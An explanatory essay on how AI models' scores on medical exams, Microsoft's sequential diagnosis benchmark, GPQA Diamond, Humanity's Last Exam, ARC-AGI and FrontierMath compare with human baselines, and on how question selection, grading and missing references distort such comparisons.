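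Yaneva and colleagues conclude that the results look consistent with a pass on Steps 1 and 2 CK, though this isn't certain. A pass on Step 3 is more doubtful. The sample questions for that step were noticeably easier than the real exam's, so ChatGPT would probably have scored below 60% on a real version in at least two of the three rounds, and nobody tested it on the patient simulations. ChatGPT also answered 76 of the 377 questions correctly in some rounds and incorrectly in others.

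### MedQA and the word "expert"

Most claims about medical AI since then rest on a different set of questions, MedQA, which Jin, Pan and colleagues introduced in *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (2020). They collected medical exam questions freely available online, some from real exams and some from mock tests. The English part has 12,723 questions, including 1,273 in the test set. According to Yaneva and colleagues, the vast majority come from test-preparation websites and were never on the USMLE. They may therefore be easier or harder than the real exam's questions, and the 60% pass mark doesn't automatically apply to them.

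Jin and colleagues also deleted one wrong option from each question, leaving four. This makes guessing easier. If a candidate knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest at random among n options, the expected score is

k + (1 − k)/n.

Someone who scores 60% on five-option questions, guessing at random when they don't know, knows half of the answers. The same person would score 62.5% on four-option questions. Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022) reported in *Can large language models reason about medical questions?* that a GPT-3.5 model had reached the passing score on MedQA. It scored 60.2% with a system that combined 100 sampled answers per question, which is just short of the passing score after this rough correction for the number of options.

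Google's medical model Med-PaLM passed by a wider margin, scoring 67.2%. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reported 86.5% for its successor, Med-PaLM 2. That paper describes progress towards physician-level performance, but a later survey, *Reviewing Clinical Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025), repeats the stronger claim that the model "consistently performed at the 'expert' physician level" on exam questions.

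The MedQA paper gives no human score. Jin and colleagues left it out because candidates vary so much, with the best students earning almost full marks and the weakest failing. Liévin and colleagues later listed two human figures, 60% for passing and 87% for an "expert", and other papers have reused them. Like GPQA's expert average, the 87% figure doesn't give a percentile, even if it is accurate. It is also unclear whether specialists would do best on this exam, because it covers all of medicine at the level of students and new doctors, and a cardiologist with 20 years' experience may have forgotten much of the biochemistry.

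*MedXpertQA* (2025), a harder set of medical questions, uses the label "expert" even more loosely. It compares models with a human baseline called "Expert (Pre-Licensed)", which consists of senior medical students and trainees who are preparing for exams like the USMLE and are not yet licensed to practise.

### Replacing or hiding the correct option

A multiple-choice score can also overstate what a model knows if the model recognises the right option without working through the case. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked each altered question and confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of them. Six models answered those 68 questions in their original and altered forms, reasoning step by step.

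All six models scored lower on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%. Llama-3.3-70B dropped the most, from 80.9% to 42.6%, and the other three models dropped between 26 and 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, so a drop suggests that models rely on familiar patterns.

The drop is large, but its cause is less certain. Exam questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best next step. With the best option gone, a candidate has to decide whether the second-best is wrong or merely less good, which is a different and probably harder judgement. The clinician's check excluded 32 of the 100 altered questions, so the substitution often didn't produce a usable question. Bedi and colleagues also didn't test any people. Doctors might lose 5 points on the altered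 questions or 25, and without that figure the experiment can't be used to revise a model's rank among them.

Bedi's team ran its tests in March and April 2025, and all six models are now old. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two trained to reason at length, lost the least accuracy, so current models may well lose even less. In a more recent study of a different alteration, *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) hid the answer options and had another AI model compare the written answers with the answer key. Across 2,576 questions from MedQA and two similar sets, the average accuracy of 12 models fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least about 24 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did best without options, falling from about 90% to about 66%, a figure derived from the paper's costs per correct answer.

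Lucky guesses account for only about 6 of the 31 points lost. By the formula above, a model that scores 82.3% on four-option questions would score about 76% without them. The wording of the questions probably explains some of the rest. *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, the 2022 paper that introduced Med-PaLM, includes an example question about which "of the following ultrasound findings" has the strongest association with abnormal chromosome numbers. Without the list, a reasonable answer may differ from the one in the key.

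Grading can also affect scores. When Kung and colleagues removed the answer options in 2023, physicians graded the responses and ChatGPT's score rose slightly, from 49% to about 54% with unclear answers counted as wrong. Nananukul and Kejriwal used an AI grader, and an independent expert agreed with 49 of the 50 verdicts they checked, so grading errors are unlikely to explain the result. But they too had no human scores for the altered format. None of the 14 models they tested was a Claude or Gemini model, and stronger systems might lose less accuracy.

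Nananukul and Kejriwal found less support for the suspicion that models have simply memorised the test. They showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models could do this for about a quarter of the questions, and all models were more accurate on questions they could reconstruct, by 7.4 points on average. Yet every model gave most of its correct answers on questions it could not reconstruct.

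### Full exams and clinical work

Excluding image questions matters much less for newer models, which can read images directly. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* tested four models from 2025 on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam, including those with images. Overall scores ranged from 95.6% for Grok-4 to 97.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini got 96.1% of the image questions right and 97.6% of the others, so excluding the image questions would have raised its score by only 0.4 points. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok-4 were still significantly weaker on image questions, but their overall scores were so high that excluding those questions could not have changed whether they passed.

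GPT-5.6 Luna and Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus now score 94.7% on MedQA, and even the weakest of Nananukul and Kejriwal's 14 models scores 67.5%, which is above 60%. Doubts about the 2023 pass marks therefore no longer matter. The evidence for expert-level performance is more mixed. The best models beat the listed expert figure by 7.7 points on MedQA but remain 6.2 points below it on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams.

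Whether high exam scores predict good clinical work is a separate question. Yaneva and colleagues note that, besides passing these exams, people must complete medical school and a residency to get a licence, and there they demonstrate skills that multiple-choice questions don't cover. The exam score is a useful signal for human candidates partly because they have also had that training, which a model has not.

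Other kinds of written tests give mixed evidence. In the Med-PaLM 2 study, physicians preferred the model's answers to those of other physicians on eight of nine criteria, across 1,066 medical questions from consumers. On mARC-QA, a set of questions designed to expose inflexible reasoning, the best models scored about 50% and five physicians averaged 66%, according to *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*. The models in both studies are now outdated.

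An exam question also presents the relevant history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. Microsoft tried to include those decisions when it compared a diagnostic system with physicians on hard published cases.

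## Microsoft's diagnostic system against physicians on published hard cases

In Microsoft's test, the solver starts with two or three sentences about a patient and must request all other information. The company's system, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), has a language model work through each case as a panel of doctors might. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) reported that it correctly diagnosed 80% of hard published cases, against an average of 20% for physicians. The peer-reviewed version, published in Science in October 2026, puts the figures at 83% and 36%. The lead fell from fourfold to a little over twofold mainly because the physicians in the newer comparison could look things up.

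### From a journal article to a test

The New England Journal of Medicine publishes difficult hospital cases for teaching, each with its final diagnosis. Nori and colleagues turned 304 consecutive cases from 2017 to 2025 into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench. Using consecutive cases meant they could not pick those that suited their system.

One case opens with a 52-year-old man in an Argentine hospital who has a fever, respiratory failure and cloudy patches on his lung images. The solver can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis, which ends the case. Requests for tests must be specific, so "blood work" is too vague.

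The gatekeeper, a language model (OpenAI's o4-mini), supplies the findings. It has the whole article, including the diagnosis, and follows rules that physicians devised. It releases only what a clinician could learn from the question asked or the test ordered, and doesn't interpret results or offer hints.

Solvers often ask for something the article doesn't mention. In early trials the gatekeeper replied that the result was not available, but this revealed that the request was not part of the published workup. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent results that fit the rest of the case, without labelling them as invented. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses flagged eight as potentially problematic and agreed that none gave away the diagnosis.

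Invented results may still make the benchmark easier than real practice. In one transcript, MAI-DxO ranks IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder, as the most likely diagnosis and orders a blood test to check. The gatekeeper invents a normal result, and the disease drops to third place. Real tests sometimes miss a disease or wrongly suggest one. Invented results are less likely to mislead in this way, because the model inventing them already has the correct diagnosis. Physicians get the same help, so this probably affects the absolute scores more than the gap between MAI-DxO and the physicians.

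OpenAI's o3 then marks the diagnosis from 1 to 5, using a scale written by physicians. A 4 means a minor omission that would leave treatment largely unchanged. A 3 means the right general category of disease but a major error, for example about its cause or location. SDBench counts only 4 and 5 as correct, even though a family doctor who gets as far as a 3 and refers the patient to the right specialist may have done the job well.

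In the main results, MAI-DxO also ran on o3, so the same model produced and marked the diagnoses. As with the AI markers of NVIDIA's Olympiad proofs, the judge could have missed the same errors the system made, which would have inflated the score. To check, Microsoft's own physicians marked 56 diagnoses from the system and 56 from people. They disagreed with the AI judge on five of the 112, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict. Even if all five had been in one group, that group's score would have changed by only nine percentage points.

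### Five roles and a price list

SDBench also counts costs to discourage solvers from ordering every possible test. A series of questions counts as one $300 visit, which ends when the solver orders a test. Test prices come from a large US health system's 2023 list.

MAI-DxO has one language model play five roles:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding.
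- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best distinguish between them.
- Dr. Challenger looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests where they would be as informative.
- Dr. Checklist checks that test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees whether to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. o3 on its own suspected antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in the hospital, asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

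Nori and colleagues tested several versions of the panel. One tracks its spending and can cancel expensive tests. A second version, the ensemble, runs several panels independently, and another panel chooses the final diagnosis. The table shows the 2025 results.

| Solver | Cases | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 56 | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 304 | 49.3% | $2,745 |
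| o3 alone | 304 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 304 | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO, standard | 304 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO, ensemble | 304 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

o3 alone is already almost 59 points ahead of the physicians. The standard panel adds 3.3 points, which is not a statistically significant gain, but it cuts costs by 40%. Weaker models gain more accuracy from it, and the average improvement across models was 11 points. The comparison with physicians is therefore mostly a result about o3, while the savings come from the panel.

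The physicians saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI scores in the table cover all 304. MAI-DxO solved 83.9% of the physicians' 56 cases, so the table slightly understates its lead. It also outscored every physician, the best of whom scored 41%. Its strict percentile rank in this group is therefore 100%, but the group consists of 21 generalists.

### What the physicians couldn't use

The 21 physicians practised in the US or the UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They questioned the same gatekeeper through a chat window, with no limit on time or tests.

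The physicians were not allowed to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues had a good reason for this ban, because the original articles are online and a search could have turned up the answer. Some search engines also show AI-written summaries, which would have mixed AI help into the human baseline.

But the ban also took away things that physicians use at work, such as treatment guidelines and advice from colleagues. The AI had no internet access either, but it had been trained on a vast amount of text. Martínez's open-book objection to GPT-4's bar exam result is stronger here, because a family doctor has no reason to memorise diseases they may never see.

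The physicians had no formal time limit but spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. Nori and colleagues asked them to complete as many cases as possible and didn't tell them whether their diagnoses were right. On average, each physician completed 36 cases in about seven hours and solved seven. With a real patient, they would surely have thought for longer or come back to the case the next day. Physicians who spent more on tests tended to be more accurate, which may mean that extra effort helps or that better diagnosticians order more tests.

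Another difference was that physicians made one request at a time, while MAI-DxO could ask up to five questions or order three tests at once. When Nori and colleagues limited the system to one request at a time on the 56 cases, its accuracy stayed at 83.9% and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991.

### How a fourfold lead became a twofold one

The 2026 version of the study used GPT-5 for its main tests. Antipov (2026), in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов*, reports that MAI-DxO solved 83.2% of the 304 journal cases, while physicians who could use reference works and the internet solved 36.1%. Physicians without those resources solved 22.3%, close to the 19.9% reported in the preprint.

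The new version also has a second set of 325 cases, from patients who came to hospital through emergency departments. The table shows these results beside the preprint's figures for the 56 cases that both the physicians and the system attempted.

| Comparison | Physicians | MAI-DxO | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, journal cases, no references | 19.9% | 83.9% | 4.2 |
| 2026, journal cases, no references | 22.3% | 83.2% | 3.7 |
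| 2026, journal cases, with references | 36.1% | 83.2% | 2.3 |
| 2026, emergency cases | 46.8% | 80.3% | 1.7 |

The system's accuracy hardly changes from row to row, so the ratio depends almost entirely on the human score. If the physicians with and without references were otherwise alike, references raised the human score by 13.8 points. That is an increase of more than half, but it closes less than a quarter of the gap with the system. It may also overstate the benefit of references, because a physician with internet access might find the published case, which the 2025 ban was meant to prevent.

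Microsoft AI's announcement of the 2025 results, *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, described the system as more than four times as accurate as experienced physicians. That phrase omits that the physicians were all generalists and worked without reference materials. Some of the 2026 coverage was more careful. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reported that the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, also specified the kind of doctor. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, gives both ratios for the journal cases in the text, but the subheading also applies the 3.7 figure to emergencies, where the correct ratio is 1.7.

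As in the preprint, the language model accounts for most of the lead. GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the journal cases, so the panel added 4.3 points. Whether the system saves money depends on its budget setting. Without a budget, it spent $5,431 per case, 15% more than the physicians' $4,725. With the tightest budget that Antipov lists, it spent $1,303 and solved 79.6%. These are list prices for simulated tests and don't represent savings in any hospital, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

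### Patients who are always ill

The journal's editors had picked the 304 cases for difficulty and teaching value, though the researchers didn't pick them to suit the system. A few have common diagnoses, such as Covid-19 pneumonia, while others have diagnoses as rare as a hormone-producing tumour that causes low blood sugar in a newborn.

Selecting unusual cases probably hurts physicians more than a model. Doctors learn to consider common explanations first because most patients with a cough have a common illness, but that habit leads to wrong answers in a collection of published puzzles. The emergency cases, which EconoTimes describes as more typical, fit this explanation. MAI-DxO leads by 33.5 points on them, compared with its journal-case leads of 47.1 points over physicians with references and 60.9 over those without. The system still wins clearly on the emergency cases, so the selection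 of unusual cases can explain only part of its lead.

The journal set also contains no healthy people and nobody with harmless symptoms, so Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure false positives, meaning diagnoses of disease in people who don't have it. Suppose 20 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have a serious disease. An AI system detects 16 of them but also diagnoses a serious disease in 5% of the other patients, which is 49 people. A physician detects only nine but raises a false alarm for 1% of the others, about ten people.

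On a test of only the 20 sick patients, the system would score 80% and the physician 45%. That test would leave out the 49 people the system sent for biopsies or treatment they didn't need. Whether the system or the physician is better for the clinic depends on how harmful a missed disease is compared with a false alarm. MAI-DxO's real false-positive rate could be much lower than 5%, or higher.

### Cases the models may have read

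Although the articles are behind a paywall, models may have seen some in training. Nori and colleagues tested for this with the 56 newest cases, from 2024 and 2025, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. They also hid these cases from the developers until the system was finished, so nobody could tune it to them.

MAI-DxO solved 83.9% of the 56 newer cases and 81.9% of the full set, so there is no sign that it benefited from remembering the older cases. With only 56 cases, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so this comparison could have missed a modest benefit. But memory can't plausibly explain its 64-point lead over physicians on the same 56 cases.

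A result like this applies to one generation of models, because cases that were new to o3 could be in a later model's training data. The test would then need fresh cases. The journal keeps publishing them, so SDBench is easier to renew than a fixed set of exam questions. Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO on one case the day it was published.

### One generalist or a whole hospital

In real hospitals, specialists or teams usually handle cases this difficult, as TechCrunch pointed out in a comment that 박 relays. Nori and colleagues make the same point about cancer, where a primary care physician forms the first hypotheses and refers the patient to an oncologist, who directs the tests that settle the diagnosis. They ask whether such a system should be compared with an individual physician or with a hospital's team of generalists and specialists.

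Microsoft attributes the AI's strong results to its combination of a generalist's range and specialists' depth, which it says no single doctor can match. That combination is an advantage, especially for patients far from a specialist. But neither version of the study tested specialists or teams, so a large hospital can't tell from the results whether the system would diagnose these patients better than its own staff.

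A team of physicians could do much better than its individual members. If five physicians each had an independent 36% chance of solving a case, at least one would get it right 1 − 0.64^5 = 89% of the time. The true figure would be lower because physicians tend to struggle with the same cases, and the team would still have to recognise the right answer when a member proposed it. Even without a specialist, though, five generalists with references might well come much closer to MAI-DxO than one does.

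Microsoft could have tested this with fairly little effort, because the physicians already worked through a text chat that several could have shared. Others may soon be able to try, since 박 reports that Microsoft will give researchers the evaluation code and the method for estimating costs. Independent tests would also be valuable because, according to Antipov, the 2026 paper's 15 authors all work for Microsoft and own its shares, and nobody else has replicated the result.

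### Simulations and real patients

The wider dispute in 2026 was whether results like these justify saying AI is better than doctors. In the medical journal JAMA, Emanuel and Khosla argued that AI already surpasses physicians on several cognitive tasks. The American Medical Association objected that many of the studies they cited were simulations.

The objection's description of SDBench is accurate. In the transcript with the invented blood test, the patient's reply to an opening question includes "orthopnea requiring three pillows", which is how a clinician would record breathlessness when lying flat. A real patient might say only that she has been sleeping badly, and leave the doctor to find out why. The solver also never examines anyone or reads a scan, since the gatekeeper supplies the findings as text. In this respect SDBench resembles the licensing questions with the images removed.

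Yet SDBench's simulation is relevant to a claim about cognitive tasks, because it isolates choosing the next test and weighing its result from bedside skills. Emanuel and Khosla have the stronger argument on that narrower claim, at least when the comparison is with individual generalists. The American Medical Association is right that a simulation can't show that patients would be better off. Antipov notes that the 2026 study didn't measure the quality or safety of treatment, or what happened to patients after diagnosis.

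Tests on real patients' records are closer to medical practice than simulations are. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study by Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, which included cases from the hospital's emergency department. The researchers graded an OpenAI reasoning model's diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. Those cases came from ordinary emergency work, so the result can't depend on journal editors' preference for unusual cases. But the patients had already been treated, and the model didn't question them or affect their care.

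Evidence about people who use these systems is less favourable. In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians with access to GPT-4 did no better at diagnostic reasoning than physicians with conventional resources. GPT-4 is now old, but the trial shows that a capable assistant doesn't automatically improve a doctor's decisions. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, a consumer product from OpenAI, and found that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies. It advised people with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when they should have gone to an emergency department. A system that can identify rare diseases after a full set of tests may still be poor at judging who needs urgent care.

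Microsoft's next study is also with Beth Israel Deaconess. Patients will receive their usual care and separately interact with MAI-DxO, and researchers will compare its conclusions with physicians' independent conclusions. 박 reported in October 2026 that the study had begun, while EconoTimes described it as planned and gave no start date. The study will include real patients' vague and incomplete answers, which the gatekeeper leaves out. Because the patients' care will not depend on the system, a good result would support a claim about diagnosis. Establishing whether patients recover better would still require a trial in which doctors act on the system's advice.

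## Questions kept because people or models got them right or wrong

The physicians in Microsoft's study faced cases that journal editors had chosen for their difficulty. The builders of several well-known AI benchmarks go further and keep or drop each question based on which people or models have already answered it correctly. Selecting questions this way can create or hide a gap between people and AI, even when the ability of both stays the same.

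Many claims that AI models outperform people with PhDs are based on GPQA Diamond. It is part of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, released in November 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) explains that domain experts wrote the questions. Other experts, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field, answered 65% of them correctly. Skilled people from outside the field answered 34% correctly, even with unrestricted web access and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

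Diamond consists of the 198 questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. This rule makes sense because the author's answer is probably correct if two experts independently reach it, and the question probably requires expertise if most clever non-experts get it wrong even with web access.

But the rule also largely determines the validators' own scores. If the builders applied it strictly, the two experts score 100% on Diamond by definition, even if some of their correct answers were lucky guesses, and the non-experts score below 50% regardless of their ability. Measuring how well experts do on these questions requires new experts who weren't involved in selecting them.

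### How the filter changes an expert's score

Suppose experts have a 90% chance of answering each question in one half of a test and a 40% chance in the other half. Their average is 65%, the same as on GPQA. Two experts both get an easier question right with probability 0.9² = 0.81, and a harder one with probability 0.4² = 0.16. Out of 1,000 questions, 405 easier ones and 80 harder ones survive. A new expert can expect to answer

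(405 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.4) / 485 = 82%

of them correctly. In general, if p is an expert's chance on a given question, the new expert's expected score is E[p³]/E[p²], where E is the average over all the original questions.

Equally able experts therefore average 65% on the full test. On the kept questions, new experts average 82%, while the two experts whose answers were used for the filter score 100%. The rise from 65% to 82% is because the kept questions are easier for experts. The other 18 points are luck, because the filter keeps only questions that those two experts happened to get right.

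The effect depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If experts had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the filter would drop more than half of the test, and a new expert would still average 65% on the remaining questions. If the chance were 75% on half of the original questions and 55% on the other half, a new expert would average 68% on the remaining questions.

### Four expert scores

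In 2024 OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model had beaten them. The announcement omits the experts' score, but a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts it at just under 70%. The table compares that score with three figures that LabIndex, a third-party benchmark catalogue, lists for the original validators.

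| Expert score | Who answered | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original validators | Full set |
| 74% | The same, discounting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | Full set |
| 81.3% | Original validators | Diamond |
| Just under 70% | Experts recruited by OpenAI | Diamond |

If the 81.3% figure is right, the builders can't have applied the rule strictly. They may have kept some questions that an expert answered wrongly but later recognised the mistake. The validators still helped to choose the questions, so the score of OpenAI's new experts is the better baseline.

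With one answer per question, o1 scored 77.3%. That is 12 points above the lowest expert figure and four points below the highest, so the claim that it beat PhDs depended on the choice of baseline. The claim also depended on o1's physics score, which was 92.8%, compared with 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't specify how many experts took part, how long they had or whether they could search the web, but it does caution that the result doesn't mean o1 is more capable than a PhD in all respects.

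The new experts scored only about five points above the full-set figure, compared with 17 in the invented example. Perhaps the questions vary less in difficulty, or OpenAI's experts were less well matched to the questions than the original validators were. The second half of the rule also tends to lower experts' scores, because it removes questions that outsiders can answer, many of which are probably easy for experts too.

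Other publications often confuse these figures. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes Diamond as the questions "where PhD experts achieve 65% accuracy", but 65% is the score for the full set. *FrontierScience*, a paper from OpenAI, gives an expert baseline of 70% but credits it to the original GPQA paper.

GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out. In September 2026, Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, or 189 of the 198 questions. That is well above all four expert figures, so the choice of expert figure no longer affects whether models or experts score higher.

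### Questions that models failed

Other benchmark builders keep the questions that AI gets wrong. Keeping only those questions, or only the ones that people get right, can make a person look much better than an equally good model. Suppose a person and a model each solve 60 of 100 tasks, with 36 solved by both. On the 60 tasks that the person solved, the person scores 100% and the model 60%. On the 40 that the model failed, the person scores 60% and the model 0%.

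*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) selected questions because models got them wrong. Its 2,500 questions cover over a hundred subjects and came from nearly 1,000 experts, mostly academics. Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A short-answer question qualified only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one got it right. From more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

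On the finished exam, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Contributors had used these models to filter questions, so the scores largely reflect how often a model gets a question right after failing it the first time. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". Filtering doesn't fully explain them, though, because Grok 2, which wasn't part of the filter, scored just 3.0%.

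Phan and colleagues describe a significant gap between AI and the "expert human frontier" but give no human score. Each question's author knows the answer, so the implied human standard is the combined knowledge of about a thousand specialists. One sample question asks for the closed syllables in a line of Biblical Hebrew and another asks how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and few people could answer both.

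Those model scores date from early 2025, so they don't show how current models perform. Phan and colleagues thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year.

They filtered the questions because leading models already scored over 90% on MMLU, a popular older benchmark, which left little room to tell the models apart. A test that models mostly fail can stay informative for longer. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* lists "expert human superiority" as one ingredient of the traditional recipe for a benchmark. An initial human lead on such a test is therefore partly a design requirement.

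### What filters do to faulty questions

Keeping only the questions that models fail also raises the share with wrong answer keys. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in. Suppose 20 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and models solve 80% of the others. The filter keeps 196 sound questions and all 20 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 2% to 9%.

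Human review can remove some of these, but reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After later audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. They point out that some answers rest on a contributor's own experiments or on a decades-old paper, so a dissenting expert isn't always right.

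GPQA's requirement that experts agree has the opposite effect, because two experts will rarely both choose a wrong answer. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 new experts check worked solutions to the 198 Diamond questions, and the experts marked only seven questions as unreliable. They could see the official answers, so this check doesn't provide another human score. Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* credits GPQA's expensive cross-checking with keeping the benchmark useful for two years, until late 2025.

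Recchia and colleagues also built a set that shows how selecting questions a model got wrong affects human scores. They took 319 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, chosen so that a version of GPT-4 had got 80% wrong according to the answer key. Two clinicians then answered each question. They could search online and spent a median of 29 minutes per question, but each clinician agreed with the key only 51–59% of the time. Neither clinician agreed with the key on 97 of the questions.

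Other papers list an "expert" score of 87% for MedQA as a whole, about 30 points higher than the clinicians scored on the filtered set. Most of these clinicians worked in the UK and were answering American questions, and they had read GPT-4's answers, which may have misled them. Even so, much of the gap probably comes from the selection. A human score from the full set would therefore be far too high a baseline for the filtered set, and the clinicians' lead over GPT-4's 20% is weak evidence of who is better at medical questions in general.

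### Puzzles that at least two people solved

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the first version's private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every task.

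The second version is harder, and the gap between individual and combined scores is much larger. In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public, who succeeded in 62% of 13,405 attempts. They kept a task only if at least two people had solved at least part of it within two tries. On the final set, people succeeded in 66% of attempts, or 75% if every task counts equally. Their combined score was 100%, because at least two people solved each task.

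A task can meet this standard even if most people fail it. If each of ten people has a 30% chance of solving it, there is an 85% chance that at least two will succeed.

In May 2025 the best models scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, far behind people by any of these measures. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's results page. That is well ahead of the average participant, but someone who compares it with the 100% human figure could still report that people are better.

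The filter is meant to remove puzzles with unclear or faulty rules, but these can be hard to tell apart from puzzles that are merely difficult. In *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of 200 analogy puzzles, participants averaged 69%, and at least two people solved each of 192 puzzles (96%). One of the other eight depends on Kepler's second law. Only one of the six people who tried it knew the law, so the puzzle might have passed with six different people.

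ARCANA's builders therefore kept all eight tasks. Dropping them would have raised the 96% to 100%. The average would have risen only to 71–72%, assuming six people tried every task.

### Moves in an unfamiliar game

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) uses small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal. Ten people tried each game, and the builders used only games that at least two of the ten finished. At launch they reported that humans could solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%.

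The human 100% is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI's score depends on how many moves it needs. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the AI takes *a* moves, it scores (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, so an AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25%. The baseline is roughly the median among people who completed the level, so it excludes those who gave up, as METR's human completion times do.

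A typical participant scored the same way would get well below 100%. Someone who took 30 moves on a level with a baseline of 20 would get 44% for that level, and someone who gave up would get zero. The best AI system at launch scored 0.5%, so people were surely far ahead, but by less than a factor of 100.

That lead lasted only months. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that the record rose from 7.8% to 30.2%, and ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The harness, the software that runs the model, can also make a large difference here. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the harness carried forward only the notes the model selected. It scored 99.9%, at a lower effort setting, when the harness also preserved its earlier reasoning.

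A score of 100% means the system used about as many moves as the baseline. On a level that five out of ten people completed, the baseline is the third-best result, so a system that matches it does better than seven of the ten.

### One team or eight

FrontierMath is a benchmark of 300 difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code, but not use generative AI.

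Epoch AI chose the problems to test reasoning more than breadth of knowledge. Seven were accessible to talented undergraduates, and the other 16 came from four fields that suited the experts taking part. Epoch AI acknowledges that this choice favours people, because the full benchmark covers more fields than any one person can know well.

The eight teams solved between 13% and 26% of the 23 problems, with an average of 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved five, or 22%, which was more than the average team. Together, the teams solved eight problems, or about 35%, including all five that o4-mini solved.

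Epoch AI thinks the fair human figure for these problems is 20–30%, between the average and the combined score. The average is probably too low because no team had experts in all four fields. The combined score is too high because people get up to eight tries at each problem and the model gets only one.

Combining several runs also raises an AI's score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 especially hard FrontierMath problems in each of two runs, but eight different problems across both. A combined human score should be compared with a combined AI score from the same number of tries.

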